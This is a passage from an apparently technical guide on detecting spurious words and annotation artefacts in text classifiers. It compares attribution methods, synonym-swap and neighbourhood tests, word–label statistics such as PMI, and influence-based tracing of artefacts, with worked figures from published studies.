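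The table gives the lowest and highest precision for BERT over three datasets: short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

| Method and setting | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
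| Integrated Gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding as baseline | 0.16–0.81 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.10–0.14 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A word's gradient is a vector with hundreds of numbers, and somebody has to reduce it to one. Taking the vector's length found the single token almost every time, while averaging its entries found it in 41% of texts. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of the uninformative starting input mattered a lot. (The padding row also computes gradients from probabilities instead of the network's raw outputs, which made a difference only for this method.)

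The length of the gradient isn't the right measure for every case. It found only about half of the two-token shortcuts with an LSTM, an older kind of network. Gradient times input did badly on BERT but found the single-token shortcut every time with the LSTM. The length also has no sign, so it can't show which class a word favours.

LIME did well on single tokens when it had enough copies. On the Wikipedia comments, going from 100 to 1,000 copies raised its precision for the single token from 0.67 to 0.98. It usually worked better when missing words were replaced with an unknown-word token rather than BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because the mask token doesn't appear when BERT is trained on the classification task. That fits the condition that a model should have been trained on damaged text.

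These numbers come from a single run with one trained copy of each model, and the methods tested did not include SHAP or anchors. The protocol also tests local word scores, whereas a word-impact ranking adds an aggregation formula and filters, either of which could drop a word that the local scores had identified.

### More realistic shortcuts and newer evidence

Made-up tokens that always determine the label are easy for a ranking to find. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names instead, so that one actor went with positive film reviews and another with negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but the classifier, built on the language model GPT-2, still learned them. When the researchers put the "negative" actor into positive reviews, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84% to 54%. When shortcuts appeared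 in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled every review containing the actor associated with the opposite label.

They then compared how well different methods' scores separated the planted name from random names. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients. Their own new method traces the decision through the parts of the network that move information between words. It matched LIME on one measure and beat it on another.

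Rankings can miss words as rare as these names. A word that appears in 0.3% of documents occurs in about three documents in a test set of 1,000, too few to pass Mor and colleagues' filter, although a word this rare can evidently ruin many predictions.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and BERT is older, so the precision figures above don't show which method works best on a classifier built on a current language model. The protocol can still be used on such classifiers, because it only requires that the analyst can train them.

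*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP scores of 116 internal features of a language model with how the output changed when the researchers altered each feature directly. The correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of the effect and was not significant for its direction. These features aren't words, so the result may not transfer to word rankings. Still, before relying on the sign of a word's SHAP score, an analyst could remove the word from a few documents and see which way the probability moves.

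### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Researchers running a planted-word test know which word to look for, but an analyst searching for artefacts usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group, and the classifier learned to rely on it. Methods that highlight important parts of an image generally pointed to the tag when an X-ray contained it, but gave little indication that anything was wrong when it didn't. They also tended to raise false alarms by highlighting the tag for classifiers that ignored it.

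They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty classifiers. With the warning, people who saw highlighted images still gave a median rating of 3, and only those who saw scores for named visual concepts gave a median of 2.

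*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It compares explanations from models with and without the correlation. However, an analyst who doesn't already suspect a correlation normally has only one model and no clean version to compare it with.

A word-impact ranking covers the whole collection, unlike the explanations of single images that Adebayo and colleagues tested, but the analyst still has to recognise a problem when she sees it. In the ranking for coronavirus tweets, "co" is useful only to someone who wonders where it came from. The ranking also can't show some faults, such as a reliance on text length, because no word corresponds to them.

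### Scores that change when the prediction doesn't

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) showed that small changes of wording can greatly alter a text's explanation without changing the prediction. They tested this on five datasets and six network designs. A ranking over thousands of documents is probably harder to distort than a single explanation, unless the same people wrote many of the documents. Spammers, for instance, might have a reason to distort the ranking and write enough of the documents to do it.

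Chance can also change the scores. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which two nearly equivalent models, trained from different random starting weights, produced different explanations. The scoring may have caused the difference, or the models may really rely on different words. Scoring the same trained model twice with different random seeds avoids this ambiguity, since any difference must then come from the scoring.

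The earlier work also found that a model with random weights may get the same word scores as a trained one, so one simple check is to compute the ranking for an untrained copy of the classifier. If the two rankings are much the same, the ranking can't reflect what the classifier learned.

### How people misread word scores

Readers may misinterpret even faithful scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with the strength of each word's colour indicating its importance. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers chose the colour strengths at random, so ideally only the colours would have affected the ratings.

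Other factors, including the word's length, position in the sentence and capitalisation, also affected the 7,500 ratings in this study and two further studies. Short words tended to get lower ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of length and capitalisation on Wikipedia texts, including with real SHAP scores.

Bar charts removed the effect of word length in Schuff and colleagues' experiments, so printing a bar next to each word in a ranking seems sensible. Their participants were laypeople reading highlighted sentences, however, and analysts reading ranked lists may behave differently. The effect of sentiment is harder to fix with better graphics. Words with strong sentiment received higher ratings, perhaps because people expected emotional words to matter in reviews. An analyst may similarly dwell on "wonderful" and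 skip "co".

The analyst may also be able to invent a reason for almost any word, as with "Christmas" and spam. To test this, a colleague can mix a few words from the middle of the ranking into the top 20. If she explains those just as easily, her explanations are weak evidence that the ranking can be trusted.

### A short checklist

Before sorting the words into genuine and spurious, the analyst should try to break the list:

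- Score the same classifier again with another random seed. A word that drops out of the top 20 needs more evidence before she spends time on it. If she can afford to retrain the classifier as well, she can see whether a suspicious word survives a new training run.
- Use another scoring method, preferably from a different family, such as LIME alongside gradients. If the methods disagree about a word, as they did about "eastwood", she should change the word in some documents and look at the predictions.
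- Use another sample of documents. A word that ranks high in only one sample may owe its place to a handful of texts.
- Plant a made-up word in training texts of one class, about as rarely as the faults she hopes to find. Then retrain, confirm that the classifier reacts to the word, and see where it lands in the ranking. If it isn't there, the ranking may be missing real shortcuts of the same frequency.

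## Separating spurious words from words the task needs

A ranking can pass all these checks and still mix words the task needs with words it doesn't. In Mor and colleagues' toy reviews, the ten strongest words for the non-spam class after filtering were "small", "broke", "disappointed", "waste", "would", "smaller", "cheap", "thought", "money" and "poor". Several are obvious complaints, but "would" and "thought" have no clear meaning on their own.

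Looking words up in a dictionary of positive and negative terms is a quick but unreliable way to separate spurious words from words the task needs. Wang and Culotta tried this with a dictionary of about 7,800 terms. It lacked "typo", which is a real complaint in a book review, and couldn't distinguish "joke" in praise of a funny man from "joke" in "This movie is a joke". The method worked even less well for toxicity, since a word like "unhappy" is negative but not toxic.

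### Reading the words in context

The method that takes the least work is to read each word in a few of the texts that contain it, using a written rule for what counts as genuine. Wang and Culotta's criterion is that the word should be a determining factor if all else is equal. This is easier to apply as a thought experiment in which the analyst replaces the word with another that fits the sentence but means something different. If a careful reader would then have a reason to change the label, the word is genuine in that sentence. For example, replacing "masterpiece" with "documentary" removes the praise from a film review, but replacing one director's name with another does not change the opinion of the film.

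Whether the task needs a word can depend on context. Mor and colleagues report that 80% of the occurrences of "thought" are in non-spam reviews, where it typically expresses disappointment with a product. (How striking the 80% is depends on the share of non-spam in the whole collection.) Replacing "thought" with "knew" in "I thought it would be bigger" removes the disappointment, so the word helps convey it there, but "thought" expresses no disappointment in "my son thought it was great".

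Even then, the analyst has to decide whether disappointment is a reason to call a review non-spam. If the label depends on who wrote the review and why, disappointment arguably isn't a reason, because a competitor could pay for disappointed reviews too. By that stricter rule, "broke" would also be spurious. The analyst therefore has to define the label in the rule before anyone starts reading.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether a word determined the sentiment of the sentence it appeared in. Three workers judged each word from five sample sentences, answering yes or no according to what held for most of them. Their agreement was fairly good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect). For 25 words, the researchers also collected judgements based on every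 sentence containing the word, and these matched the five-sentence verdicts for 84% of the words. Five sentences therefore seem enough for a first pass, although about four words in 25 would get a different verdict from a fuller reading. Some of the five should probably come from texts with the other label, where a spurious word looks most out of place.

Wong and colleagues (2025) examined a classifier of what students say while solving a problem together. They themselves judged whether the 20 words with the strongest average SHAP scores in each of six classes made sense. For the class "building shared understanding", words like "radius", "diagram" and "wheelbase" made sense to them because they came from the mathematics problem and didn't occur in the instructions for working together.

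"Alcohol" was harder to explain. It counted in favour of three other problem-solving classes, including "sense-making". The researchers went back to the dialogues and found that the students had been working out how wide a road must be for vehicles to drive on it safely, and had started talking about drinking and driving. This explains how the word got into the ranking, but alcohol isn't a sign of sense-making, and the researchers judged it spurious.

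The classifier also did reasonably well on "regulating scripting", with an F1 score of 0.62, even though "02" and "ten" were the only positive words in that list. So a good score on a class is weak evidence that the classifier uses genuine words for it.

### Comparing datasets and swapping synonyms

An analyst can check 20 words in about an hour but needs help with hundreds. Wang and colleagues automate much of the sorting in three steps. They score the words, compare the scores across two datasets, and then replace the words they still suspect are spurious with synonyms.

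The scores come from attention weights. BERT builds a summary of each text and predicts the class from it, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes to that summary. For each occurrence of a word, Wang and colleagues average the weights over the network's parallel attention units and multiply the result by the probability of the predicted class, with a minus sign if that class is negative. They then average over the collection and divide by the total for all words, which gives a share I_w. The final score is

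Î_w = log I_w − λ / log(1 + c_w)

where c_w is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty for rare words. With λ = 8 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 11.5, a word that occurs ten times loses 3.3, and one that occurs a thousand times loses 1.2. (The logarithm exists only for positive numbers, so words that lean towards the negative class presumably need a list of their own with the signs reversed.)

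The penalty keeps one-off words like "lavender" off the list, but it also excludes rare names. The top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 had only 28 words in common, so it seems worth trying several values, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to λ. The choice of attention mattered less. Annotators confirmed 34% of the final top 50 words for film reviews as spurious when the method used Integrated Gradients, compared with 32% when it used attention.

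Next, they run the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task. For example, they might test a classifier trained on film reviews on reviews from Yelp, a site for rating restaurants and other businesses. They rescale the scores on each dataset to run from 0 to 1, then subtract one score from the other for each word. "Good" and "terrible" matter in both datasets, so they fall down the list of suspected spurious words. A film-maker's name should matter only for films, so it rises to the top.

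However, this comparison can also flag words the task needs. Suppose "delicious" scores 0.90 on restaurant reviews and 0.20 on film reviews, where it hardly ever occurs, while "burgers" scores 0.85 and 0.15. Both differences are 0.70, so the comparison flags both words equally, although only "delicious" is praise. "Ambitious" has the same problem in film reviews.

The comparison can also miss spurious words. Ravuru and Srivastava object that it works only if one of the datasets lacks the faulty pattern, which is rarely true if the same annotation procedure caused the fault in both. In natural language inference, for example, two datasets whose crowdworkers received similar instructions may both tie "never" to contradiction, and the comparison would then remove "never" from the suspect words along with "good". An analyst should therefore choose a second dataset that was collected and labelled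 differently, not just one about a different subject.

Wang and colleagues' third step should show that words like "delicious" are not spurious. Unlike the thought experiment, it replaces a word with one that should mean the same. Changing "delicious" to "tasty" should not affect the answer of a classifier that has learned to recognise praise for food, but it may affect the answer of one that has only linked the word "delicious" to a label.

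For each suspect word, they collect synonyms from three sources: word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, the lexical database WordNet, and DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They put each synonym into every sentence that contains the suspect and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after. If the difference is below a threshold δ, they remove the suspect from the list.

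"Bread" stayed on the list. The classifier correctly classified a review as negative when the reviewer complained that a container let homemade bread go stale, but replacing one occurrence of "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction to positive. In a positive review of a remote control that mentioned a remote-control app on an iPhone, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" made the prediction negative. Neither substitution gives a reader a reason to change the label.

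Crowdworkers then judged the top 50 suspects after each step. The table gives the percentage they confirmed as spurious.

| Reviews | After scoring | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon, kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For kitchen products, the scores alone were nearly enough to find spurious words, since the list was already full of words like "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". For films, comparing datasets added only one spurious word to the top 50, and most of the improvement came from the synonym step. Even in the final list, crowdworkers considered 34 of the 50 film words genuine. Deleting the whole list would mostly remove words the classifier needs, so the procedure seems better suited to choosing words for a person to review than to replacing that review.

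These percentages don't show how many spurious words the procedure missed. Wang and colleagues could check this on a dataset of short biographies, where the task was to tell surgeons from other physicians. Its builders had kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender would predict occupation. Of 12 gendered words that should have no influence, such as "she" and "mr", the procedure ranked six among its top ten suspected spurious words and nine in the top 50. That is a good result, but the link between gender and occupation was unusually strong.

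### Whether synonyms are a fair test

The synonym step assumes that the replacement keeps the meaning and that the classifier could have learned the new word during training. Both assumptions are questionable.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines programs that try to fool classifiers by swapping in synonyms. One program takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word. In 26,600 swaps it made in news texts, only about 20% of the new words matched the sense of the original, while 75% were synonyms of some other sense. For example, replacing "recommend" with its synonym "urge" can produce "I highly urge it", which is no longer a recommendation.

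Adjusted word vectors like those Wang and colleagues use did no better. On average, a word's 30 nearest neighbours included 0.2 synonyms in the right sense, one synonym in the wrong sense, and about 27 words that were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. Requiring a minimum similarity, as Wang and colleagues do, helps remove unrelated words, but it was poor at separating right senses from wrong ones. It scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect filter 1.

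These figures may overstate the problem for Wang and colleagues' procedure. The attack program kept swaps that helped to fool a classifier, which probably favours bad swaps, and Chiang and Lee counted a word as a synonym only if WordNet listed it as one. Still, bad swaps tend to leave genuine words on the list of suspects rather than clear spurious ones. Replacing "iPod" with "iPhone" is inaccurate but hardly matters, because neither device is a reason to like a remote control. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" removes actual praise, so if the prediction changes, the classifier may be right to change it, yet "recommend" stays on the list.

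Rare synonyms cause the same kind of error. A classifier may handle "delicious" correctly but not "toothsome" because "toothsome" never occurred in its training texts. If accuracy dropped when "toothsome" replaced "delicious", that would show a weakness in the classifier's vocabulary for praise, but it wouldn't make "delicious" spurious. Pretraining on general text probably reduces this problem without removing it. An analyst can guard against both errors by reading the proposed synonyms and dropping those that hardly occur in the training texts.

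A language model can now do the replacement more carefully. In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, one model makes a counterfactual edit, a minimal rewrite that removes the suspected feature but keeps the correct label. A program checks that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks that the label is still correct. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two collections of film reviews, after statistical tests had picked out ten words or word patterns in each that were strongly associated with a label. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and removing them lowered the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because these were sentiment words and so part of what the task measures. A rewrite that keeps the praise in other words should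 leave the prediction unchanged. The synonym step should give the same result for "delicious", although the film-review result comes from a single trained model.

### Training a classifier to sort the words

Wang and Culotta use a second classifier to predict whether a word is spurious. People must first label a few hundred words to train it, so it takes more preparation than the methods above, but it needs no synonyms.

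Instead of inventing replacements, it looks for natural ones in the data. For each sentence s that contains the word w, a program takes up to five words on either side of w and searches for the most similar context around some other word. Let y be 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, and let s* be the best match for s. The estimated effect of the word is

τ_w = average over sentences s containing w of (y_s − y_s*)

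For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, so this pair contributes 2. "Under the direction of spielberg" and its match, "under the direction of kevin", both come from positive sentences, so that pair contributes 0. If most pairs for a word have opposite labels like the first pair, the word is probably genuine.

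Good matches don't always exist, so Wang and Culotta give the second classifier, a logistic regression, several features besides τ_w, including the average similarity of the matches, the effect computed from only the five closest matches, and the word's coefficient in the original model. For film reviews, the average similarity had a larger coefficient (1.3) than τ_w (0.8), and a word with closer matches was more likely to be classified as genuine.

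Two annotators labelled the training words and agreed on 96% of them. Most of their disagreements were over slang terms or abbreviations that one of them didn't know. The table shows how well the classifier sorted words it hadn't seen. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5.

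| Words from | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on a related dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

An AUC of 0.78 is high enough to help decide what to read first, but too low to trust the classifier's label for any one word. Training on labels from the related dataset worked about as well on average, so an analyst may only need to label words once. The differences within a row may be partly chance, since the toxic datasets had fewer than 120 labelled words each. Many of the mistakes involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches. Among the toxic comments, the classifier rated "parasites" as one of the five most likely spurious words, though the annotators had labelled it genuine.

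### Neighbourhood analysis

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither labelled words nor a second dataset. The method requires access to the network's internals both before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which a network pretrained on general text learns the classification task.

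A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar lists are neighbours. Chew and colleagues feed words to the network one at a time and compare each word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. In one experiment, they filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included negative words such as "disappointing", "flawed" and "fooled".

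Real data gave similar results. In film reviews where 92% of those containing "spielberg" were positive, the name's neighbours changed from similar-looking names, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg", to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable".

To turn this into a number, they take the word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its 100 nearest afterwards, and have a reference classifier rate each one alone. The spurious score is

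(1/K) · Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ | f*(nᵢ) − f*(nᵢ′) |

where K is 100, nᵢ and nᵢ′ are the i-th neighbours before and after, and f* is the reference classifier's probability for the positive (or toxic) class. After training on the filtered reviews, "movie" scored 67.4 percentage points and "film" only 0.03. So the fault hadn't spread to the nearest synonym, which is some support for the synonym test.

In that experiment, the reference classifier was trained on unfiltered reviews. An analyst with real data usually has no such clean model, so Chew and colleagues use the suspect classifier as the reference. If it misjudges some of the neighbours too, the score will reflect those mistakes. Domain words are probably at risk of being mis-scored again, because a classifier that learns "typo" is a complaint should also move the word closer to words like "disappointing".

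Human annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 suspected spurious words for film reviews, 43% for toxic comments and 40% for Amazon reviews. Chew and colleagues compare the first figure with the 32% from Wang and colleagues' procedure, but the two groups of annotators answered different questions. Chew and colleagues asked whether the word was causally related to the labels, and gave "amazing" as an example of a word that is and "computer" as one that isn't.

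### Words on which analysts disagree

Both percentages also depend on votes that a reasonable analyst might contest. For film reviews, annotators confirmed words such as "recycled" and "sitcom" as spurious in Wang and colleagues' study, and "not" in Chew and colleagues' study. "Average" was among the words confirmed as spurious for Amazon reviews. But a critic who calls a plot recycled is usually complaining about it, and "average" is faint praise at best. The sentiment these words convey depends on the phrase around them, so forcing annotators to choose between genuine and spurious loses information. Wang and colleagues added an "unsure" option, but most annotators didn't choose it. A category like "depends on the phrase", with an example in the instructions, might work better.

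Other disagreements are about what the classifier is for. A director's name is spurious if the classifier has to determine whether a reviewer liked a film. But a cinema might want to predict from early descriptions how well audiences will like a film. The director's record is relevant to that task, so "spielberg" becomes a genuine word, even with the same texts and the same coefficient.

"Wheelbase" raises a similar question in the education classifier. It is a reasonable sign of shared understanding as long as every group of students works on the same problem about vehicles on a road. If a school uses the classifier with a problem about compound interest, "wheelbase" is useless, and the classifier may not recognise that students are building a shared understanding of interest rates. Wong and colleagues' positive judgement of the word holds for their task but perhaps not for other lessons.

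A word can be informative and still unacceptable. Even if most surgeons are men, a classifier that reads "she" as evidence against "surgeon" will make more mistakes about female surgeons, and its purpose may rule out using gender at all. The written rule should therefore state the question the label answers, the texts the classifier will be used on, and any information it may not use. Two analysts can then label the list separately and discuss the words they labelled differently. If they still disagree about "spielberg", they probably have different uses in mind, and whoever is responsible for deploying the classifier has to choose between those uses.

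## Tracing words back to faults in the dataset

After deciding that a word is spurious, the analyst still has to find out why the classifier relies on it. The word may co-occur with the label in the training data, or the network may have learned the association in pretraining. The easiest check, which doesn't require running the classifier, is to count how often each word appears with each label in the training set and compare the counts with the ranking.

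### Counting words and labels

The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word w and a label c occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(w,c) = log₂ [ P(w,c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

P(w,c) is the share of texts that contain the word and have the label, P(w) is the share that contain the word, and P(c) is the share that have the label. Suppose an inference dataset has 100,000 hypotheses and three equally common labels. "Nobody" occurs in 300 hypotheses, and 270 of those are contradictions. If the word and the label were independent, about 100 of the 300 would be contradictions. The ratio of 270 to 100 is 2.7, so the PMI is log₂ 2.7, or about 1.43 bits.

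PMI ignores how common a word is. If "zeppelin" occurs in two hypotheses and both happen to be contradictions, its PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the highest value possible with three equal labels. One remedy is to add a constant to every count first. Adding 100 to each of a word's three label counts lowers "nobody" to 0.89 bits and "zeppelin" to 0.02. Another is local mutual information (LMI), which weights PMI by frequency:

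LMI(w,c) = P(w,c) · PMI(w,c)

The odds ratio is the odds of the label in texts with the word divided by the odds in texts without it. In hypotheses with "nobody", the odds of a contradiction are 270 to 30, or 9. In the other 99,700 hypotheses they are 33,063 to 66,637, or about 0.5, so the odds ratio is about 18. The table also includes "not", a weaker but much more common sign of contradiction.

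| Word | Hypotheses | Contradictions | PMI (bits) | LMI (bits) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 300 | 270 | 1.43 | 0.0039 | 18.1 |
| not | 6,000 | 3,600 | 0.85 | 0.0305 | 3.2 |
| zeppelin | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 0.00003 | infinite |

LMI ranks "not" first because the word affects the most examples. PMI and the odds ratio rank "zeppelin" first, although it appears in only two hypotheses, and both would be contradictions by chance one time in nine. An analyst who sorts by PMI or the odds ratio therefore needs a minimum count or a significance test.

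PMI values for different labels aren't comparable, because the maximum PMI for a label c is log₂(1/P(c)). That is 3.3 bits for a label on 10% of the texts but only 0.15 bits for a label on 90%. In a collection where most comments are acceptable, every word in the PMI list for "acceptable" will therefore look harmless, even one that appears only in acceptable comments. The odds ratio has no upper limit.

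### Comparing the counts with the ranking

Each word can score high or low in the counts and high or low in the ranking:

| | High in the ranking | Low in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **High in the counts** | The classifier probably learned the link from the training data. | The classifier may ignore the word, or the ranking may have missed it. |
| **Low in the counts** | The link may come from pretraining or from the word's combination with others, or the local scores may be noisy. | This word shows no fault, but the dataset may have faults that no single word reveals. |

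In the invented forum data, "Velmoran" is high in both the counts and the impact ranking, so the analyst should next find the comments that put it there. If a word is high only in the counts, she should check its score in the full table before concluding that the classifier ignores it. A rare word or a stop word may have dropped out of the ranking for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

A word that ranks high but has a low count is harder to interpret. The analyst can start by retraining the classifier without the texts that contain the word. If the word still ranks high, the training set can't be the only source. But a low count can also hide a real link in the data, as happened with numbers in film reviews.

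### Annotators' habits in inference data

To build SNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers photo captions. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used PMI to look for patterns in these sentences.

Workers could quickly write a false sentence by denying what the caption described, which is why they used "nobody" and other negations. They could quickly write a true one by dropping detail, such as by describing people playing football in a park only as "outdoors". For a sentence that might be true, they often added something the caption didn't mention, such as a purpose.

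In their summary of this work, Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *GrASP*, report that a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 67.0% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time. (The 57.7% cited earlier for models that see only the hypothesis comes from a different paper.)

The artefact can occur even when every label is correct. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about a football match, so correcting labels wouldn't remove the artefact, which comes from how the workers wrote the sentences. MNLI has it too. Ravuru and Srivastava found that 53% of MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, with an odds ratio of 2.86.

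### Whether every correlated word is suspect

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues (2021) argue for a much stricter rule. They say that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label by itself, because its meaning depends on the rest of the text. In an ideal dataset, the share of contradictions would be the same with or without "nobody", or any other word, and any word for which the shares differ is suspect.

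One can test a word against this standard by comparing its label share p̂ with the overall share p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of texts containing the word. For "nobody", z is about 21, far beyond chance. But z also grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose 35% of the hypotheses with some word are contradictions, compared with a third overall. If the word occurs 300 times, z is 0.6, which is nothing unusual. If it occurs 30,000 times, z is 6.1. With enough data nearly every word becomes suspect, so an analyst who follows this rule will need a minimum effect size as well.

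Some words, however, are genuine evidence for a label. A negative review can contain "masterpiece", but people mostly use the word as praise, and a sample of film reviews in which it had no connection with praise would be strange. Ravuru and Srivastava likewise distinguish sentiment words from negation in a hypothesis, which is logically independent of whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The strict rule therefore seems reasonable for inference, where half of the input shouldn't determine the answer, but too strict for sentiment.

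In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define an artefact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but wouldn't in an ideal sample of the texts the classifier is meant for. "Masterpiece" isn't an artefact under this definition, because it would still correlate with the label in the ideal sample. "Spielberg" might not be one either, if reviewers everywhere like his films. A director's name can therefore be a spurious word without being a dataset artefact, and collecting more reviews in the same proportions won't remove its correlation with the label.

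### Ratings in film reviews

The IMDB collection of film reviews has an artefact that PMI is bad at finding. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found it by grouping whole reviews by their word scores. They scored every token by the length of its gradient and kept the five highest-scoring tokens in each review. They then turned each review into a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, zero everywhere except at those five tokens, and grouped similar vectors with a standard clustering algorithm.

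Ebert and colleagues applied this to 2,500 reviews that a BERT classifier had predicted to be negative. The top words in four of the five clusters were terms like "terrible", "awful" and "worst". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Its reviews contained phrases like "3 out of 10", which reveal the label without the rest of the review. The researchers then searched the whole collection and found such phrases in at least 12% of the reviews.

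In the sample of 2,500, 245 reviews had a rating of this kind. The cluster contained about half of them, and 98% of its reviews had a rating. When the researchers clustered the same reviews by PMI instead, only 12% of the reviews in the best cluster had ratings, hardly more than the 10% in the whole sample. "3", the slash and "10" reveal the label only in combination. Each has a low PMI because it occurs in positive reviews as well as negative ones. For example, "8/10" contains both the slash and "10".

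The clusters missed about half of the reviews with ratings, mostly because those reviews had at most one digit among their five top tokens. The classifier may have relied on the text instead in those cases, or the scores may have missed the rating. Integrated Gradients did poorly at finding the rating cluster, so the choice of local score matters here too.

Whether a rating is an artefact depends on the task. "3/10" is strong evidence that a review is negative. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artefact because they assume the classifier should infer an opinion from free text, which presumably doesn't state the label. If the classifier is meant for tweets about films, which seldom contain ratings, its accuracy on IMDB will overestimate its accuracy on tweets.

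They also tested how much a BERT classifier depended on the ratings, using 100 reviews that contained one. Removing the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from ten, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34%. Changing it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%. So for most reviews, the prediction stayed the same without the rating, but a rating that contradicted the text often changed it.

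### Finding the training examples responsible

Counts show that a word and a label occur together, but not which training examples taught the classifier to link them. To find those examples, Pezeshkpour and colleagues start from a prediction, usually a wrong one, and look for the training examples that influenced it most. An example's influence is an estimate of how much the prediction would change if that example had more weight in training. Calculating influence exactly takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use only the network's last layer. An alternative that takes less computation is to retrieve the training texts whose internal representations are closest to that of the text being classified.

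The analyst would then have to read the retrieved texts and guess what they have in common. To avoid this guesswork, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also score the words inside them. One way is to measure how fast an example's influence changes when the numbers representing each of its words change slightly. In their illustration, a classifier wrongly labels the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Scoring the words in that tweet might highlight "yo". The combined method instead highlights the exclamation mark in a training tweet, "shut up!", which suggests that the classifier has learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of abuse.

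The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a validation set, preferably of texts that the classifier finds difficult.
2. For each text, find the influential training examples and score their words.
3. Count which words come up most often over the whole set. For patterns that aren't single words, read the highlighted examples.
4. Change the suspected feature in some texts and see whether the predictions change.

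On a set of about 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, the word-impact ranking picked out "@", "!", "you" and "is", among other words. Replacing "you" with a mask token flipped 13.6% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token. The figure was 12.5% for "is" and 10.5% for "@". The word "is" also ranked high by PMI, so it belongs in the cell of the table where counts and ranking agree.

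When the method combined influence with plain gradients, a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens for 98% of the test film reviews. With Integrated Gradients on the test review alone, the figure was 78%. Results for the combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%, depending on how influence was measured and how the words were scored. Every test review also contained a rating, whereas an analyst searching for unknown artefacts can't choose test examples that are sure to contain them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

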